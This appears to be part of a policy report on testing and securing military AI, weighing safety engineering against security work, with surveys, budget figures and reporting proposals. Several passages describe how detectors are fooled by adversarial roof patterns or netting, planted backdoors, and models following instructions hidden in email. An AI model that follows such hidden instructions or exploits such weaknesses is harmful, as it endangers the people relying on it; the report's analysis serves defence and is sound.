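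The pending defence bill for fiscal 2027 goes further on testing. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would require the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, to check that autonomous weapons and military AI work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their methods in response. A test on randomly chosen pictures does not include such opponents. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds.

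The bill would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. With such records, Centcom might have been able to tell whether AI had selected the house in al-Qaim. A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would also make it an obvious target for spies. Near misses are particularly useful for finding exploitable failures because they reveal a weakness before an enemy has used it.

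The committee's text bans AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. It largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, and the committee's Republican majority agreed to include it in the draft. The full Congress could still change or remove any of it.

### Two surveys of experts

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports what worries more than 100 policymakers, military planners and technical experts about advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked these national security practitioners about military use, intelligence analysis, "red lines" in conflict, policy, and the chance of losing control of very capable AI.

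A majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept. Respondents leaned towards caution over speed, nearly the opposite of the January strategy. They named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats. They agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems, but disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered.

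A larger sample doesn't remove bias, although the survey's foreword, co-written by Project Maven's founding director Jack Shanahan, presents the sample size as a guard against it. If people worried about AI are more likely to answer a survey on AI risk, surveying more people gives a more precise but equally skewed result. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. The survey's acknowledgments include Hamza Chaudhry, who co-wrote the critique of NSPM-11 discussed above, so the survey and the critique aren't fully independent evidence.

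The finding about testing is the most useful one here because it agrees with evidence from outside the survey, such as the cuts at DOT&E and the unfilled posts that GAO found. The catastrophe estimates are much weaker evidence because they reflect respondents' beliefs, and nobody has a track record of predicting such events.

Researchers gave different answers in a 2025 survey by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank. O'Brien's team asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. Each area got a score for importance (how much solving its main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm) and for tractability (how much progress extra money could bring within two years). The team ranked the areas by multiplying the two scores.

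The survey's top-ranked area was the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow. Tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons came next, followed by tests for deception and scheming. Because there were few specialists and many areas, many scores depend on a handful of people, and small differences in rank mean little. The survey also set a high threshold for severe harm, at around 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. A patch that hides one convoy would fall below that threshold, even if the convoy decided a battle.

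Both surveys therefore focus more on dangers from very capable models than on enemies fooling the systems that armies already use. Their limited coverage of evasion attacks isn't evidence that practitioners consider such attacks unimportant.

### What Chinese military writers say

Chinese defence experts have written openly about weaknesses in their military's AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of their journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The experts complained about a shortage of good military data, weak testing and evaluation, and networks that an enemy could attack or jam. Some doubted that commanders could trust systems whose reasoning they couldn't follow.

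China is short of training data partly because it hasn't fought a major war since 1979 and so has little recent combat material. A detector trained mostly on exercises and public pictures may do badly against an enemy's real camouflage, much as the US Air Force's program failed when the sensor angle changed.

The articles' authors may exaggerate problems to win funding, or repeat American research without knowing how China's own systems perform. Most of the articles also predate today's language models. Still, they suggest that Chinese specialists take the reliability of military AI seriously, whatever their commanders do in practice. That fits poorly with the White House's claim that America's rivals field such systems with little regard for human oversight, although neither the articles nor the claim provides evidence about systems in service.

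Articles in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, also discuss "counter-AI operations" against an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. American researchers worry about attacks on roughly the same targets, so each side is publicly studying how to make the other's systems fail in ways it fears its own could fail.

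## Whether treating safety as security improves the defences

A safety engineer examining a target-recognition model asks what could go wrong and how often, while a security specialist asks who would gain from a failure and how they could cause it. When a government treats AI safety as a security matter, the security specialist gets more of the budget and more say over what to test. Whether this improves the defences depends on what each of them would find.

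### Two toolkits for one detector

American military safety engineers work from the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E. They list a system's hazards, rate each one for severity and probability, reduce the risks they can, and check that the reductions worked. An official then formally accepts the risk that remains.

Suppose an army buys a detector that looks for missile launchers in drone video. One hazard is that the detector labels a school bus as a launcher and the army fires at it. The engineers rate this hazard "catastrophic" because people would die, then estimate how likely it is. Slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, give example probabilities from an older edition of the standard. A "remote" hazard has a probability between one in 1,000 and one in a million, and an "improbable" one is rarer still. An official may accept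 the risk if the engineers judge that the detector mislabels fewer than one bus in a million. If the rate is higher, the official might require an analyst to confirm every launcher the detector reports.

This reasoning works for accidents, whose rates stay fairly stable. But an attacker may be able to trigger a one-in-a-million failure every time, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. If three crates on a bus roof reliably make the detector classify the bus as a launcher, an enemy who wants to discredit the army can load crates onto buses. The engineers' estimate of the hazard's probability then no longer applies, even though they identified the hazard correctly.

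A security team would start with a threat model. Here, the enemy wants to hide its launchers or discredit the army, and it can paint and move objects but can't get into the army's network. A red team attacks the detector within those limits and reports any pattern that fools it, and the supplier retrains the model. The team also plans how analysts will take over if the detector suddenly stops finding anything. The Department of Defense has guidance on managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems, from purchase to disposal.

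The table gives a rough judgement of what each approach would catch if people did it well.

| Problem | Safety engineering | Security work |
|---|---|---|
| Dust on the lens | Probably catches it | Probably misses it, since nobody is attacking |
| Netting that hides every launcher | Lists missed launchers as a hazard but underrates the probability | Catches it if the red team tries netting |
| Backdoor planted at the supplier | Probably misses it | Looks for it but may not find it |
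| Target list that is years out of date | Catches it if the analysis covers the whole targeting process | Probably misses it |
| Analysts who stop checking | Catches it if engineers study the users | Catches it if the exercise includes the analysts |

Safety methods need some adapting for AI. According to the reference site AcqNotes, engineers who follow MIL-STD-882E must assess hazards from AI and autonomy. But a 2023 briefing published by NDIA noted that the standard had no guidance on machine learning. In October 2024, a Pentagon working group still had the job of updating it, according to another briefing in NDIA's collection.

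Mutuel (2024) describes current safety requirements as "likely not adapted" to AI in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command. She warns that existing hazard analyses may suit AI badly and recommends adding system-theoretic process analysis, which examines a system's actions instead of its broken parts. An action can be unsafe in four ways. The detector could fail to raise an alert when a launcher is there, raise one for a bus, raise one too late, or keep an alert going after the launcher has left and a bus has parked in its place.

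None of these requires a faulty component. Dust, an old map or an enemy could cause them, so safety and cybersecurity staff can work from the same list. When the Army tried the method on its plans for future helicopters and drones, the analysts found missing connections between systems and produced new test cases. Mutuel describes the method as a possible approach, not a complete solution.

### The case for the security framing

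Safety programmes have often ignored attackers. Qi and colleagues cite a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on defending them against adversaries. The military funded that research instead, through DARPA's GARD programme. American regulators also had safety rules for medical devices, but in 2014 they had to issue separate guidance to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity, and Congress added a legal requirement in 2022. In the 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama 2 language model, the word "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of attacks on AI.

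Security agencies can also do things that a civilian safety body can't. They know what enemies are trying, can run test attacks on classified systems, and have staff on call for incidents. They are used to assuming that some attacks will succeed and planning for recovery, which suits models whose flaws engineers can only partly patch.

Treating safety as security may also persuade people who would ignore a safety argument. A commander who sees safety reviews as an obstacle imposed by outsiders might still want to test a system that detects enemy launchers, because the army could lose battles if the system is unreliable.

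The argument that treating safety as security brings money and authority is a good one, but neither follows automatically. The Pentagon adopted the language of security and speed while cutting most of the civilian posts at its operational testing office. The benefits depend on whether officials take "security" as a reason to test more or to deploy sooner.

### Khlaaf and Myers West's objection

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that officials and AI companies have mostly taken the second reading. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which often criticises the AI industry. They blame governments, AI companies and some AI safety organisations. Their argument has three steps.

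First, people who believe they are in an arms race accept more risk. If they see falling behind China as the worst outcome, almost any flaw in a model looks tolerable. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, published after their paper, put speed ahead of alignment and fits this description closely.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how AI companies use terms borrowed from other fields. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI companies, they complain, apply the term to claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining catastrophe. They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming", which in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. In AI, it often means typing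 prompts into a chatbot until it produces something harmful. Officials who recognise these terms may therefore approve a system that has not been through the checks they expect.

Finally, they argue that the weakened systems attract attackers. Military versions of commercial models share data, suppliers and weaknesses with the public versions, so an army that adopts them quickly gives its enemies more places to attack. In their view, the race to keep ahead of China may itself put the United States at a disadvantage.

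They also object to general benchmarks, because a high score on puzzles can't show that a model is fit to select targets. Aviation regulators, by comparison, approve a specific aircraft design for specific conditions.

### Starr's thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the atomic bomb and later worked on nuclear power. They chose Starr partly because he did not oppose the arms race. He supported using atomic weapons against Japan but still thought that a dangerous technology needed an explicit limit on risk.

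For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly the risk that people already accept in daily life. He also proposed a much lower design target. The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote gives this target as both 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 deaths per million, which don't match, because 0.1 per million is 10⁻⁷. Among ten million exposed people, the upper bound would allow 1,000 deaths a year. The lower target would allow either one death a year or one every ten years, depending on which figure is right.

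Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, explains why there is both an upper bound on a plant's risk and a lower target. Engineers can only estimate the risk, and they may be wrong. If they aim for the lower target and miss by a factor of 100, the plant will still be well within the upper bound.

Starr also distinguished two ways of counting harm. On a societal scale, one person disabled for a year is no worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. On an individual scale, the first is worse because one person bears all the harm. He thought autocracies and military organisations rely too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies use both. Experts should calculate the risks and leave it to elected representatives and regulators to decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West believe AI companies now both calculate the risks and decide which are acceptable.

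They illustrate an engineering threshold with safety integrity levels, which rate how dependably a system must perform when needed. The levels could apply, for example, to software meant to block strikes on schools. The last column below adds the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the software meets each level's minimum, using the 3/n rule from the section on official tests.

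| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

A buyer who had to set a safety threshold would at least know how much testing to ask for. But the threshold doesn't replace the threat model, because the trials don't cover inputs that an enemy chooses.

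The history is also more complicated than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the responsible official is willing to accept without further mitigation. That usefully makes someone sign for the risk, but the public doesn't vote on an acceptable number of deaths. In the nuclear industry, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, objected that risk assessments assumed that plants had no design faults and always followed safety rules, although inspectors reported more than a thousand violations a year.

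Some of the paper's technical claims are outdated. Its claim that the networks behind current models can't solve tasks outside their training data is hard to reconcile with models that broke into Britain's hardest test network by forming hypotheses and running experiments. Greater capability doesn't make a model reliable, though. The paper's point about red-teaming still holds well, because a failed attack proves little. The claim that weakened systems attract attack is plausible given the experiments, but no public case from a war confirms it.

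### Delay as a risk

People who favour speed can reply that soldiers also die while a system is being tested. Suppose a detector would save ten soldiers a month, and six more months of testing would prevent an accident that kills 30 people. Sixty soldiers would then die because of the delay, twice as many people as the testing would save. If the detector would save only two soldiers a month, the delay would lead to 12 deaths and the testing would be worth doing. There appear to be no public estimates, for a real military system, of how many lives it would save each month or how many deaths further testing would prevent, so neither side can settle the argument this way.

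Proponents of speed also tend to compare AI with the people it would replace, who make mistakes too. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. An army choosing between a detector and a team of analysts can hardly avoid comparing them, but average performance would mislead it because all copies of a detector share the same blind spots.

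The best argument for speed is that ordinary use exposes faults quickly. If a chatbot makes a certain error once in 10,000 questions, a test with 300 random questions has only a 3% chance of revealing it. Half a million daily users asking one question each would run into it about 50 times a day.

Early fielding helps correct errors only if someone notices them. A user will probably spot a travel form with the wrong date, but when a detector misses a camouflaged launcher, its users see nothing to report. The enemy may learn about the miss first, because it knows where the launcher was. Early fielding therefore makes most sense for office tools whose mistakes are easy to see and do little harm, and least sense for systems that an enemy is trying to hide from.

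Michael Aaron Cody argues in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) that rapid adoption also creates weaknesses outside the model, because it gives spies more accounts, stored files and software connections to try. He cites research in which people often disclosed more to a chatbot than to a person or a questionnaire, and worries that soldiers will grow careless as the tools become routine. His article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how much soldiers have disclosed so far.

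### When "AI security" means guarding laboratories

Some specialists in attacks on AI models complain that "AI security" has come to mean too many things. The term can refer to protecting an AI system from manipulation, using AI to attack or defend computer networks, or stopping foreign spies from stealing models from companies such as OpenAI. The specialists fear that concern about theft is displacing concern about manipulation. A company could protect its models perfectly from theft and still sell an army a model that follows instructions hidden in an email.

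Official statements partly support this. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said he was concerned about companies releasing "cyber weapons" such as Anthropic's Mythos. His concern was what a model could do to others, not how easily someone could fool it. The US defence act for fiscal 2026 is broader and also covers prompt injection and tampering.

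Guarding AI laboratories helps an army in one way, by keeping enemies from stealing a model's weights and practising attacks on them. It doesn't help if the army uses a model whose weights anyone can download, and it helps little if anyone can pay to use the model.

### Where the two sets of measures conflict

Even a government that pays for both kinds of work has to make trade-offs. Qi and colleagues give the example of adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool but usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

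Suppose a detector misses 2% of plain trucks and 60% of trucks with an adversarial pattern on the roof. After adversarial training, it misses 10% of plain trucks and 20% of painted ones. If q is the share of trucks that carry the pattern, the training reduces the total number of misses only when

0.02(1 − q) + 0.60q > 0.10(1 − q) + 0.20q

This is true when q is greater than one in six. An army whose enemy rarely paints its trucks would do better without the training. But the enemy sets q, and may start painting them once it learns that the detector is vulnerable. The figures are invented, but any army with such a detector faces the same choice.

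Security specialists can also reject measures that would prevent accidents. They tend to consider a defence broken once a single attack gets past it, whereas a safety engineer may value anything that halves the number of errors. A filter that prompts for confirmation when an image is blurred won't stop a determined enemy, but it might still prevent a bus from being hit by accident in fog.

The foreword to the Pentagon's safety standard similarly warns that a measure designed for only one discipline may create hazards in another. For instance, a lock that stops intruders from changing a detector's settings could also stop a soldier from switching the detector off.

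### Secrecy and repair

Treating a flaw as a security matter usually means keeping it secret. A good reason for secrecy with AI is that an enemy can keep using a published flaw if retraining only partly fixes it. But secrecy also does harm, because engineers who aren't told about a flaw can't fix it.

Qi and colleagues describe how, during the Cold War, American officials found it easier to share nuclear safety methods with other countries than nuclear security methods, because sharing security methods could reveal weaknesses in American systems. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), so negotiators had to specify which one they meant. A government that treats all its work on AI failures as security may become unable to share even its methods for preventing accidents.

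The cases in earlier sections give evidence both for and against secrecy. Openness about the attack on the Go program KataGo helped the program's developers, but it also helped players who wanted to use the attack. Microsoft could fix the Copilot flaw because outside researchers told the company about it. Before the Minab school strike, an analyst's note about the changed site never reached the targeting database. Nobody has shown that secrecy rules kept the note out, but rules that limit who can see a warning could easily have the same result.

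These cases suggest that everyone who can repair a flaw should learn of it before the public does. They don't show how much secrecy slows repair. Measuring that would require data on how long militaries take to fix known flaws in their AI, and no such data appears to be public.

### Reporting flaws in AI

A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software usually reports it privately, and the company releases a patch. The flaw also gets a number in a public list so that customers can check whether they have the affected version. The American system for tracking these flaws had a contracting failure in 2025. In June 2026, lawmakers responded with a plan to write into law the role of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, in the system (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*).

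This routine works well for flaws in the software around a model, as with Copilot, but less well for flaws in the model itself. A researcher might report that a certain netting hides trucks from a detector. The netting may work 80% of the time, and on rival detectors too, so the researcher would have to decide which suppliers to tell. After retraining, it may still work 15% of the time, and it isn't obvious whether the supplier can then call the flaw fixed. Customers also couldn't rely on a version number if the supplier retrains the model every month.

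A House subcommittee proposed a better-suited reporting programme in May 2026, in its draft for the fiscal 2027 defence act. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the Pentagon programme would collect reports of both incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident could be unintended harm, a system operating outside its approved limits, or a marked drop in performance. A vulnerability could be any exploitable weakness or systemic problem that might affect a mission or create a safety risk. Staff could therefore report that a detector keeps missing trucks without first working out whether an enemy is responsible.

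According to the alert, no federal programme yet tracks AI incidents and vulnerabilities comprehensively. Wiley's lawyers, who advise contractors, warn that the plan could slow adoption and make companies reluctant to share unfinished models. They also consider its protections weak, because the draft promises only that a good-faith report won't "alone" lead to action against a contractor.

Other proposals overlap with this one. A bipartisan Senate bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). An executive order from June set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" involving AI companies, according to Stassis. If the clearinghouse takes only reports of attacks, it will miss flaws that an enemy hasn't used yet.

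### Whether attacks find ordinary errors

If testing by attack also found the errors that happen without an attacker, a government could rely on security methods and lose little. There is some evidence that it does. Researchers attacking KataGo found an unrelated flaw in its play, and researchers looking for planted backdoors in TrojAI also found natural trojans, which are similar weaknesses that nobody planted. Qi and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of image recognition in which a defence that attackers had already beaten still made the model considerably better at handling everyday image distortions.

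Safety engineers have begun to borrow from red-teaming. SERC (2026), a systems engineering research centre that works for the Pentagon, recommends that testers stop relying on fixed performance scores and search for inputs that disprove a system's safety assumptions. For example, a computer could vary the fog, the camera angle and the dirt on the lens until a detector fails, whether or not an adversary could arrange those conditions. However, this recommendation isn't evidence of how many errors the method would find.

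The two kinds of search still find different failures. Attackers look for failures that someone would want to cause, so they may spend weeks on a roof pattern and never test a dirty lens. They also tend to concentrate on the model. A red team ordered to fool a detector would have no reason to compare the target list with a current map, the kind of check that might have prevented the Minab strike.
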